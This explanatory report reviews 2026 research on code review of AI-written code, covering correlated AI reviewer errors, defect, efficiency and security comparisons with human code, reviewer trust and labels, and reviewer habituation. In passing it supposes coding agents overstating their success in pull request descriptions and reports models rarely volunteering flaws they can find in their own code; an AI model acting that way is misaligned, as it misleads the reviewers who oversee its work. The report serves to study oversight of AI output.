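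Measured correlations between models' errors fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, the two reviewers in the example would both miss a defect about 13% of the time. These judges weren't reviewing code, so the figure is only a rough guide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the overlap may not go away as models improve.

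The same overlap can occur between the author and the reviewer. If a model leaves out the suspension check because it didn't consider suspended accounts, another copy of that model may well overlook them too. CRBugBench detection rates may therefore overstate how many bugs an AI reviewer would catch in AI-written code. The benchmark's changes go back to 2015, so people must have written many of the bugs, and an AI reviewer had no special reason to share their blind spots.

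An obvious remedy is to have a different model review the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. For CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues combined three reviews of each change and found that three different models did no better than one model used three times. Using a different model is an easy precaution, but there is only weak evidence that it makes a review independent.

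The same text can also mislead different models. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The models accepted the author's account without checking it against the code. This is a serious weakness when the author is an agent that may overstate its success.

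Better protection comes from evidence that neither model produced. If someone had already written down that suspended accounts must not get in by any route, an AI reviewer could compare the login code with that rule instead of with the agent's description. Tests that people wrote for the rule would be better still. AI reviewers rarely gather such evidence. In CRBugBench, running code made up only 8% of their steps. They also do badly at reviewing changes to written rules. When Yang, He and Zhou had three AI reviewers check changes to agents' instruction files, the reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised.

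Yang and colleagues conclude from CRBugBench that companies can skip human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would have minor consequences. Meta's RADAR is mostly limited to such changes, but its safeguards are less independent than the number of steps suggests. Both the Diff Risk Score and the AI reviewer are language models that read the same code, so they may both treat the same harmful change as routine. The gates that exclude whole areas of code work even when both models are wrong.

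## Whether AI-written code is riskier than human code

The author's identity affects the decision rule only through p, the chance that a change contains a serious defect. People who would review AI code like a stranger's often assume that AI raises p, while those who would review it like a colleague's see the engineer who submits it as a better guide to p. Several large comparisons of AI and human code published in 2026 reached conflicting results, partly because they studied different code and counted different things.

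### Google's 3.52 million changes

Most researchers have to infer who wrote a piece of code from its style, its comments or the account that submitted it. Tran and colleagues had Google's byte-by-byte authorship records, which they used to follow 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026. AI's share of the code rose from 29% to 69% over that year. The researchers traced the bytes to lines and functions in the submitted version, so a line that an engineer half rewrote counts as partly AI-written.

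The comparisons of quality cover only C++, a language that Google uses where speed matters:

| Measure | AI-written changes relative to human ones | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking threads (comments the author must resolve before merging) | 1.92 times | During review |
| All review comments | 1.39 times | During review |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times | During review |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times | During review |
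| Build failures | About 1.3 times | Automated checks |
| Sanitizer findings (errors, such as misuse of memory, that tools detect in a running program) | About 1.3 times | Automated checks |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times | After merging |

These ratios don't adjust for differences between the two groups of changes. The AI-written changes were much larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for the human ones. They also touched more files and contained a larger share of new code, which gives reviewers more to ask about.

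The AI changes were 2.7 times as long but got only 1.39 times as many comments, so reviewers apparently made about half as many comments per line on AI code. This rough calculation doesn't show that the AI code was better, since people may read long changes less closely. Size is also a poor predictor of discussion. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, had only modest success predicting the number of comments from what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens, including its length. Size probably explains some of the extra discussion at Google, but finding out how much would require comparing changes of similar length.

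Google counts reverts after review, so the low revert rate can't show what would happen if the company stopped reviewing AI code. In an invented example, 60 of every 1,000 AI-written changes and 40 of every 1,000 human ones arrive with a serious defect. Reviewers question the AI code harder and catch 70% of its defects, but only half of those in the human code. Then 18 AI defects and 20 human defects get through, and the AI code has 0.9 times as many reverts even though it started out 50% riskier. Other numbers would give the same ratio with AI code that was safer from the start. Like RADAR's low revert rate, Google's also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

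The clearest disadvantage of AI-written code appeared later, in production. Over the year, the computing power used by functions that AI had mostly written grew to about 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions that people had mostly written, a difference of about 5%. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times, a difference of about 8%. Part of the reason seems to be that AI wrote about twice as many loops and made less use of the standard library, where many common operations are already optimized. Warnings about needless data copying and memory allocation were also 1.39 times as common in AI code.

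Reviewers don't seem to be good at catching this waste. Tran and colleagues found no clear link between how long a review took or how many rounds it had and whether inefficient code remained afterward. When they had a coding agent rewrite 50 functions, feedback about specific kinds of inefficiency helped a little, reducing the targeted warnings by 11.1%.

Most other kinds of warning were about as common in AI code as in human code, or less common. Much of the excess came from warnings about needless copying and allocation, and from a category that consists almost entirely of warnings about header files, which tell a C++ program what other code it can use. Warnings about correctness and safety were slightly rarer in AI code, at 0.94 times the human rate. Warnings about code that might use an object after the program has discarded it were rarer still, at 0.71 times the human rate, but warnings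 about errors in converting numbers were more common.

The study can't show whether newer models write better code. It combines simple autocomplete models from early in the year with later agents, and it has no data on which model wrote which code. Engineers probably also got better at instructing the models. The ratios describe a year of rapid change at one company, so they are a weak basis for predicting how code from a current model will do.

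### How agents' code fares in open source

Acceptance rates are only a rough measure of code quality because maintainers close pull requests for many reasons. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined by hand 717 agent pull requests from popular GitHub projects. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% had clear technical failures, such as failed tests. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% without a visible explanation. Faulty code could therefore account for between 36% and 69% of the rejections.

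Acceptance is also hard to interpret. In 79.1% of the merged pull requests, the researchers saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or fixed the code personally. The code may have been good enough as it stood, or nobody may have checked it closely enough to tell.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each. Developers reverted 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people, and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Codex wrote about three quarters of the agent pull requests, so the combined agent rate was about 7.7%. That average makes AI look safer than people, but it is of little use to a maintainer reviewing a pull request from Devin.

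Even the differences between agents may not reflect their skill, because people choose which tasks to give each one. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages on later commits to the file that each pull request changed most. This method misses repairs that those messages don't mention, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

A revert undoes a whole change, but developers usually repair a fault by editing a few lines. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) therefore tracked individual lines in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as human ones. But agents' lines underwent corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate (plausibly anywhere from 5% to 112% higher). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7%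 of human lines.

That result depends on which later commits are counted as bug fixes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied a version of the same method to 2,802 pull requests from 215 projects. Agents' code had a 32% lower rate of corrective changes than human code when they sorted commits mainly by keywords such as "fix", but a 37% higher rate when they used language models to sort them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's own sorting agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 commits, so there is no reason to dismiss their result, but it is too fragile to support a claim that AI code generally contains 50% more bugs.

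The comparison also depends on how long researchers track the code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for code whose comments credit an AI tool and matched it with human code from the same projects. They found little difference in later edits after a week, but after 30 and 90 days the commits containing AI code had led to more edits, and developers had returned repeatedly to a small subset of them.

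### Security flaws

Studies disagree about whether AI-written code is less secure than human code. Kraishan found that 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained at least one suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of human ones. Mao and colleagues found that the analysis tool CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code, compared with 13.56 for human code. But Xia and Miller found that agents introduced high-severity security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line.

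Much of this conflict comes from what each group counted. About half of Mao and colleagues' alerts concerned code that is never used or has no effect, which is seldom dangerous. For high-risk alerts alone, the AI advantage almost disappears (0.514 per thousand lines for AI code and 0.52 for human code). Kraishan counted pull requests with at least one suspicious pattern, so longer ones had more chances to be included. The rate for Claude Code's pull requests was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, but their median length was more than nine times the human median. Per line, every agent's rate was close to the human rate.

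The samples differ as well. Programmers who credit an AI in a comment may check its work more carefully than those who let an agent commit code. The results also vary by programming language. In Mao and colleagues' data, AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C and JavaScript but fewer in Java and Python. These averages may therefore not apply to a particular company's code.

All three comparisons also rely on tools that look for known patterns. Such a tool can detect a password in the code, but it can't check a rule like "suspended contractors mustn't log in." Researchers can test for more of these flaws by running the finished program and attacking it.

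In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich tested coding agents running Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. They removed security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked the agents to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. They then ran the new code on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

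All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure. The share of attempts that produced a working build without the flaw fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91% to 42%. In a separate test, three of the models wrote web applications that didn't depend on the code next to them, and the average difference was only 7.8 points. Agents seem to copy flaws mostly when they have to study existing code to do the job, which is normal in a company with a large code base.

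The three models the researchers questioned found the flaw in about 70% of cases when asked to review their own flawed code. But they rarely mentioned it unasked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Asking an agent to check its own work before anyone else reads it is therefore an easy precaution, although it leaves many flaws in place.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested a wider range of flaws. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks, with instructions that described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Six models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the benchmark's attacks in only 25.1%. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was one of the six but ranked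 in the middle.

The 25.1% doesn't mean that three quarters of ordinary AI code is insecure. The researchers chose places where developers had already made a serious mistake, and the original code would have failed every one of these security tests. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to people, so their results can't show that AI is worse than human programmers. They are more useful for showing which flaws AI tends to leave in:

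| Kind of flaw | Share of attempts that worked and were secure, all six models |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Unsafe handling of files and paths | 24.3% |
| Missing or wrong access rules | 18.3% |
| Revealing information that should stay private | 0.7% |

Models did best where ordinary careful programming prevents the flaw, such as by checking that data fits in the space set aside for it. They did worst where the program needed a rule nobody had stated, such as which details to hide from which users. When Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence asking for secure code, the share of working, secure results rose by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of them and by one point for the fourth. The models still almost never protected private information.

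### What to check more closely in AI code

The login fault is a kind that models handle badly, because it breaks a rule that may not have been in the request. Reviewers of AI code should therefore spend more of their time on what must never happen: who must not get in, what a page must not reveal, and which requests the program must refuse. They should also look at the code the agent probably imitated. If an older login route also ignores suspensions, the agent may have copied the fault from it, and the team will have to fix both.

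Efficiency deserves a closer look in code that runs constantly. Using 5% more computing resources matters in a service with billions of users but hardly at all in a report that someone runs once a week. Because reviewers seem to miss this kind of waste, measuring the program's speed and memory use will probably help more than rereading the code.

Other defects don't need extra human attention just because an AI wrote the code. Automated checks already catch build failures and most problems with header files. Passwords and keys in the code are dangerous, but Kraishan found them less often in AI code than in human code, as did Mao and colleagues. Tools can also search for them in everyone's changes.

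This evidence gives the outsider view only limited support. Even if Xia and Miller's 49% increase applied directly to p, it would be smaller than the doubling that left all three review decisions unchanged in the earlier example. The differences between agents and between projects also look too large for one rule to cover all AI code. An open-source project may have other good reasons to treat AI patches like a stranger's, such as a shortage of reviewers, but it can't cite a large, established gap in defects.

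The colleague view is a better guide to how much review AI code needs than to what the reviewer should look for. Models often get access checks wrong, so a colleague's good record with hand-written code is an especially poor reason to skim the checks an agent wrote. Google's AI-written changes are large, which is also a reason to ask colleagues to split such changes up before review.

The results also don't support merging AI code unread. Xia and Miller found that when a project's share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, later commits changed or removed its agents' lines about 6% more often, relative to human lines. Such projects may have other weaknesses, and not every later change fixes a fault. But a low revert rate like Google's would be a poor guide for projects that skip review, because Google's reviewers had already sent much of the AI code back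 for changes.

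## Whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently

The extra discussion of AI-written changes at Google may have been due to their length rather than their author. If reviewers work harder just because an AI wrote a change, labeling the change as AI-written increases review effort, c in the decision rule. The label also raises the detection rate, d, only if the extra effort finds more defects.

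Most reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Experiments in which researchers changed only the label have given mixed results.

### What reviewers say they do

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matched questions about changes written by people and changes generated mainly by AI, and 64.9% gave AI changes lower initial trust, 24.3% gave both the same and 10.9% trusted AI changes more. The typical drop was one step on a five-point scale, and experience in programming or reviewing didn't predict whose trust dropped. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI change.

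| Share of respondents who | Human changes | AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Consider how well the author (or the person prompting the AI) knows that part of the code | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Consider the size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
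| Block the change if they can't settle a remaining doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For human changes, 77.9% of respondents considered the author's track record and 59.6% the author's experience. For AI changes, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% the AI tool's reputation. This focus on the prompter partly fits the colleague view, but respondents don't treat the prompter as a full substitute for an author. To check difficult logic, 70.9% would ask the author of a human change, but only 50.0% would ask the prompter of an AI change. They may reasonably doubt that the prompter knows the answer.

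Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when an AI had written the code (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human code), but less likely to accept the tests as sufficient grounds for approval. Both answers can make sense, because an agent's tests may have the same gaps as its code but still show a reviewer what the code does. More respondents said they rewrite part of the logic to check it for AI changes (20.5%) than for human ones (11.1%).

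Respondents reported using different kinds of checks on AI code, but not more kinds. Among the activities that take up their time, they ranked running the code higher, and writing feedback and weighing the design lower. Teams that review this way may lose some of the teaching that review provides.

Respondents described their own behavior, and people don't always do what they say. The question about human changes always came first, on the same page as the AI version, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast. They may also have pictured different kinds of changes for the two questions, such as a colleague's small fix and a stranger's large patch. The survey therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from authorship alone.

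### Which AI changes have to wait

Reviewers can also treat AI code differently by leaving it until later or by setting conditions for reviewing it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by the same researchers, only 13.4% of these 239 people said they now review AI changes last. Most set conditions before they start a detailed review, and only 19.2% said they apply the same conditions whoever wrote the code. Two thirds wanted automated checks to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

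The most common reason for postponing or skipping an AI change was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 64.9% of respondents chose. About half chose a very large change that nobody had split up, and as many chose missing tests for changed behavior. A third chose a contributor's failure to answer earlier review comments. Reviewers might postpone a person's change for most of these reasons too, but the question covered only AI changes, so the answers don't show whether reviewers are less patient with AI changes.

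Few respondents favored turning newcomers away. If they suspected that a newcomer was passing on AI output, 55.6% would review it only after asking the newcomer to show that they understood it, and 12.6% would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output. A professional reply to the first comments would strongly influence 82.4% of respondents, while an active GitHub profile would strongly influence 23.4%. AI can help write such a reply, so this signal may weaken too.

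Rahman and colleagues also asked how willing reviewers would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who said "likely" or "very likely":

| Kind of change | Human | AI | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 12.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 18.4 |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 18.0 |
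| Refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) | 52.3% | 19.7% | 32.6 |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 10.9 |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.9 |

The gap is largest for refactoring, probably because reviewers have to take more on trust. Suppose an engineer moves the suspension check into a separate function and says nothing else has changed. If no test covers suspended accounts, passing tests don't confirm this. A reviewer may believe a careful colleague but has less reason to believe an agent's summary.

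For security code, 78.2% of respondents gave human and AI changes the same rating, usually because they wouldn't readily accept either. Overall, the kind of change mattered more than the author. Reviewers were more willing to accept documentation from an AI than refactoring from a person. This supports the view that how much review a change gets should depend on the change itself, and suggests that many reviewers already work that way.

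The effect of authorship is probably smaller than the gaps. The AI question came second and asked about additional *human* explanation, which may have reminded respondents that a human explanation was missing.

### When only the label changes

An experiment can separate the effect of authorship from the effects of other factors that usually accompany it. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, a small rewrite of one piece of code offered in response to a reviewer's comment. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI. They also accounted for whether the revision was correct.

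The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but the code's complexity did. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, and Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported evidence that the label changed this.

Labels may still have an effect. If half the participants saw each label and about half of each group accepted the revision, the measured difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A true difference of five points could easily go undetected, but at a company that reviews 10,000 AI-written changes a month, it would alter 500 decisions. The margin is wider for wrong revisions alone because fewer participants saw one.

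Another experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), tested people who were used to AI in their work. Labels showed whether the code's author had used AI and whether the author was senior. The AI label didn't bias people's judgments of the code or the author's competence, but the seniority label biased both. Companies worried about unfair reviews might therefore look at the job titles in their review tools as well as AI labels.

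The same paper describes an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large technology company, in which reviewers penalized AI use overall. The whole penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the penalty should shrink as more people use AI. Rahman and colleagues' survey only weakly supports this, because respondents who had reviewed more AI changes reported a slightly smaller trust gap, and that pattern was statistically uncertain.

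A label may affect how people review code even if it doesn't affect what they decide. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked reviewers' eyes as they read four Python files averaging 77 lines each. People had written all the code before October 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet common, and the researchers added faults to it. Some reviewers saw a header that credited parts of the code to a fictional AI tool and gave the supposed prompt. The label was associated with more reading time but not with closer scrutiny. Comparing the code with the prompt could have added time without making reviewers more suspicious.

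Two older and smaller studies did find effects. Huang and colleagues used eye tracking and brain imaging to study 37 students. According to Rahman and colleagues, the students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-written. The supposed author was an automated repair tool from before modern language models. In 2024 Tang and colleagues had 28 participants check and repair generated code. Those who knew a language model had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. This is some of the best evidence that a label can help people find faults, but the participants were repairing code rather than deciding whether to merge it.

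### What happens in real projects

Rahman and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations from real pull requests and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human code. The gap at Google was about twice as large. The length of the changes could explain some of the extra rounds, as at Google, and so could agents that misunderstood the first comment.

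The way an agent describes its work may matter too. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Agents that organized their descriptions with headings and lists tended to get faster responses and decisions. Projects merged 82.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, which used the most structure, and 43.0% of those from GitHub Copilot, which wrote long descriptions with fewer headings and lists.

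But the median Codex pull request was open for only 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute, which is too short to read much of the description or the code. Many of these may have been changes that developers requested and then merged themselves. Differences between agents explained only about 2% of the variation in how long reviewers took to first comment. Watanabe and colleagues warn that well-structured descriptions may just accompany easier tasks or better code. A clear description is still worth asking for, but there is little evidence here that adding headings to a poor one would speed up its review.

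### Why the survey and the experiments can both be right

Singh and colleagues' participants judged only the small revision in front of them. The survey respondents were thinking of whole pull requests, where they would also have to work out what the change was for and who would fix it later. Changing a label from "human" to "AI" doesn't recreate those problems. Reviewers could be indifferent to the label and still be stricter with AI pull requests because so many arrive without a clear owner.

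The survey's figures for blocking also apply only when part of a change is probably fine but the reviewer can't verify it in time. Blocking rose by 24.5 percentage points in that situation. If one change in five (an invented figure) were like this, blocking would rise by about five points across all changes, which Singh and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed.

Drawing on practitioners' posts, Agarwal and colleagues theorize that the polish of AI code makes reviewers less attentive, while skepticism about AI makes them read more deeply. An experiment that shows everyone the same code under different labels can detect the effect of skepticism but not the effect of polish. Both could operate at once in everyday review, so team members who all say they distrust AI might still read its code less carefully than they think they do.

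These explanations don't rule out a simpler one, that some reviewers describe themselves as stricter than they are. A better test would randomly label whole pull requests in a working team, plant known faults in some of them, and measure the time reviewers take and the faults they find. Until someone does this, a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers' distrust of AI will protect it. More questions and longer waits make review more expensive even if reviewers find no more defects.

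Disclosing AI use seems more likely to delay a contribution than to get it rejected, at least when the reviewers use AI themselves. A project with a disclosure rule can reduce that delay by listing the questions reviewers will ask about AI use, so that contributors can answer them in advance.

### What a label can achieve

Without a label, reviewers have to guess whether an AI wrote the code, and they aren't good at it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the 28-person study as evidence that developers can't reliably recognize generated code without help, at least in short fragments. A label removes the guesswork, and if it's kept after the merge, it can also help a team investigating a failure learn how the faulty code was produced.

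A single label for a whole pull request may mislead reviewers when the change mixes human and AI code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises teams to decide which review decision a label should influence, then label the smallest unit of code whose record will last through the team's normal process. For example, a note that one agent wrote both the code and its tests would warn the reviewer not to rely on those tests alone.

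A label also can't show that anyone has understood or checked the code. In the survey, 33.9% of respondents put an explicit ownership statement, such as "I can explain and maintain this change," among the most useful things to have with an AI change, compared with 16.3% for a human change. They chose a named maintenance owner about as often for AI changes (12.6%) as for human ones (13.8%). Respondents apparently wanted someone to accept responsibility for the particular change, rather than just a name to contact.

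Rahman and colleagues therefore consider disclosure alone too weak. They propose that each pull request also record what a person revised, which checks were run, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. This goes further than asking submitters to note what they checked by hand. They based the proposal on what respondents said they wanted, and haven't tested whether it helps reviewers find more faults.

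## Whether reviewers keep looking closely

Reviewers who start out strict with AI-written code may not stay strict. Someone who has approved a hundred of an agent's changes without regretting any has less reason to read the next one closely, and may also be tired. This decline in scrutiny after seeing many similar, mostly acceptable changes is called habituation. It lowers the detection rate, d in the decision rule. A team can easily overlook it because an approval that missed a defect looks the same in the records as an approval of sound code.

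### Why attention fades

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why radar operators missed signals, had volunteers watch a pointer move around a clock face in small steps for two hours. They had to report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Spending an afternoon reviewing 20 nearly identical code changes is similar work, although reviewers can take breaks and most code is more interesting than a moving pointer.

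People also check a machine less when it has been dependable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers worked on several flight-simulation tasks while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had a constant level of reliability noticed 33% of its failures, while those whose system alternated between more and less reliable noticed 82%. When watching the engines was the only task, volunteers did well with either system. Reviewers usually have their own work too, so they are more like the volunteers who had several tasks.

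Rarity is a third cause. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. People who rarely found a tool gave up sooner. The share of tools missed was 7% when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe and his colleagues then found that it persisted in harder searches, even when people could correct themselves.

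Serious defects are also rare in code. If 3% of changes contain one, as in the invented feature example, a reviewer has a 40% chance of seeing none in 30 changes. Reading code depends more on reasoning than searching a picture does, so Wolfe's percentages don't apply directly.

Even if they did, reviewers would still miss fewer defects overall when defects are rarer. At Wolfe's rates, people searching 100 images miss 1.6 tools on average when there are ten to find, and 0.3 when there is one. Fading attention therefore cancels only part of the benefit of better code. It does more harm when a reviewer gets used to looking less closely at routine changes and then does the same with something like the login code, where one missed defect can do serious damage.

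### 400 reviewers over seven months

The most direct evidence about AI-written code comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*. They used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. The collection covers GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times between January and July 2025, which gave them 11,429 reviews.

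When each person's reviews are split into an early half and a late half, approvals rise from 30.1% of reviews in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it is small compared with the differences between reviewers.

For a finer picture, Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into tenths and pooled everyone's first tenth, everyone's second tenth, and so on:

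| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only commented (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments (attached to particular lines) per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments fell by 22%. Agents' pull requests didn't get shorter over the period, so reviewers weren't approving more of them just because there was less to read.

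To test whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human ones (30.7% of reviews, compared with 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for agents' changes had risen and the rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%, so the rate for agents' changes was about ten percentage points higher. The gap was wider in July, but that month's figure for human changes comes from only 207 reviews.

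This is good evidence against general leniency, but it compares monthly totals and doesn't follow the same individuals. It also doesn't explain why approvals of human changes fell. Developers may have increasingly given the easy tasks to agents and kept the hard ones. That would raise approvals for agents and lower them for people even if every reviewer stayed as careful as before.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. Approval tended to rise with experience for 65% of the reviewers they could analyze, while the date had no consistent effect. This separation is rough because experience and date increase together for every reviewer, and many of these reviewers had done fewer than 20 reviews.

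### Fewer comments or fewer problems?

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits their results best, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that if reviewers had simply learned that agents' code was good, approvals would have risen while reviewers kept inspecting as closely as before.

But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write, so approving reviews will contain fewer comments than others. If approving reviews never contained an inline comment, and all other reviews kept their average from the first tenth, the growing share of approvals alone would lower the overall average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, which is nearly the whole fall. If approving reviews averaged half a comment each, the growing share would explain a little under half of the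 fall. Either way, the reviewers whose approvals rose most would also have cut their comments most, as Yu and colleagues found.

The approval rate is ambiguous too, because it counts reviews and not pull requests. Kraishan notes that each of GitHub Copilot's pull requests takes several human reviews. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%. If the agent starts to need only one round of comments, the rate rises to 50%, although the reviewer accepts the same code as before. The rate also rose most clearly for Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

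Approvals may have risen because Copilot improved. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and they acknowledge that agents received updates during 2025 and that higher approval would be reasonable if their code got better. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, however, approvals rose by a similar amount for Codex, Copilot and Devin (between 8.7 and 9.8 points), which suggests that the reviewers changed, not just one product. But these figures come from only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. All three agents may also have improved at once, or developers may have learned which tasks to give them.

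Review times don't establish whether reviewers kept looking closely. The median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes waited longer in the queue and then got less active reading. The longer wait is plausible, but nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading.

Two of the same researchers looked for habituation in what reviewers wrote. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analyzed 10,104 inline comments from the same reviews. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often comments asked a question or called for an action. None of the four measures showed a statistically significant decline. The share of comments that asked a question or called for an action was 73.3%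 in the first tenth and 70.7% in the last. Average comment length went from 17.6 words to 17.5, so words per review fell because reviewers wrote fewer comments, not shorter ones.

Reviewers' comments did not become vaguer, as they might have if reviewers had been skimming. This is only weak evidence against habituation, because a reviewer who skims may notice fewer problems and still describe each one properly.

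The follow-up did find that the meaning of each reviewer's comments, as measured with a language model, changed over time, though in different directions for different people. Yu, Liu and Zhang propose using this drift to monitor habituation, but a reviewer who moves from the login page to the payment system will also write different comments. A company that used the drift as an alarm would mostly flag people who had changed projects. Their best program for telling a reviewer's late comments from early ones was also only modestly better than guessing.

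These two papers give good evidence that people approved agents' changes more readily as they reviewed more of them. They give much weaker evidence that people read less carefully, and none about whether more defects got through. Testing that would require tracking approved changes after the merge to see whether the ones a reviewer approved later in their sequence failed more often.

### More changes get some review

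Habituation matters only for changes that somebody reviews. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that public projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. Developers seem to have merged much of the agents' work unchecked at first, then started treating it more like human-written code.

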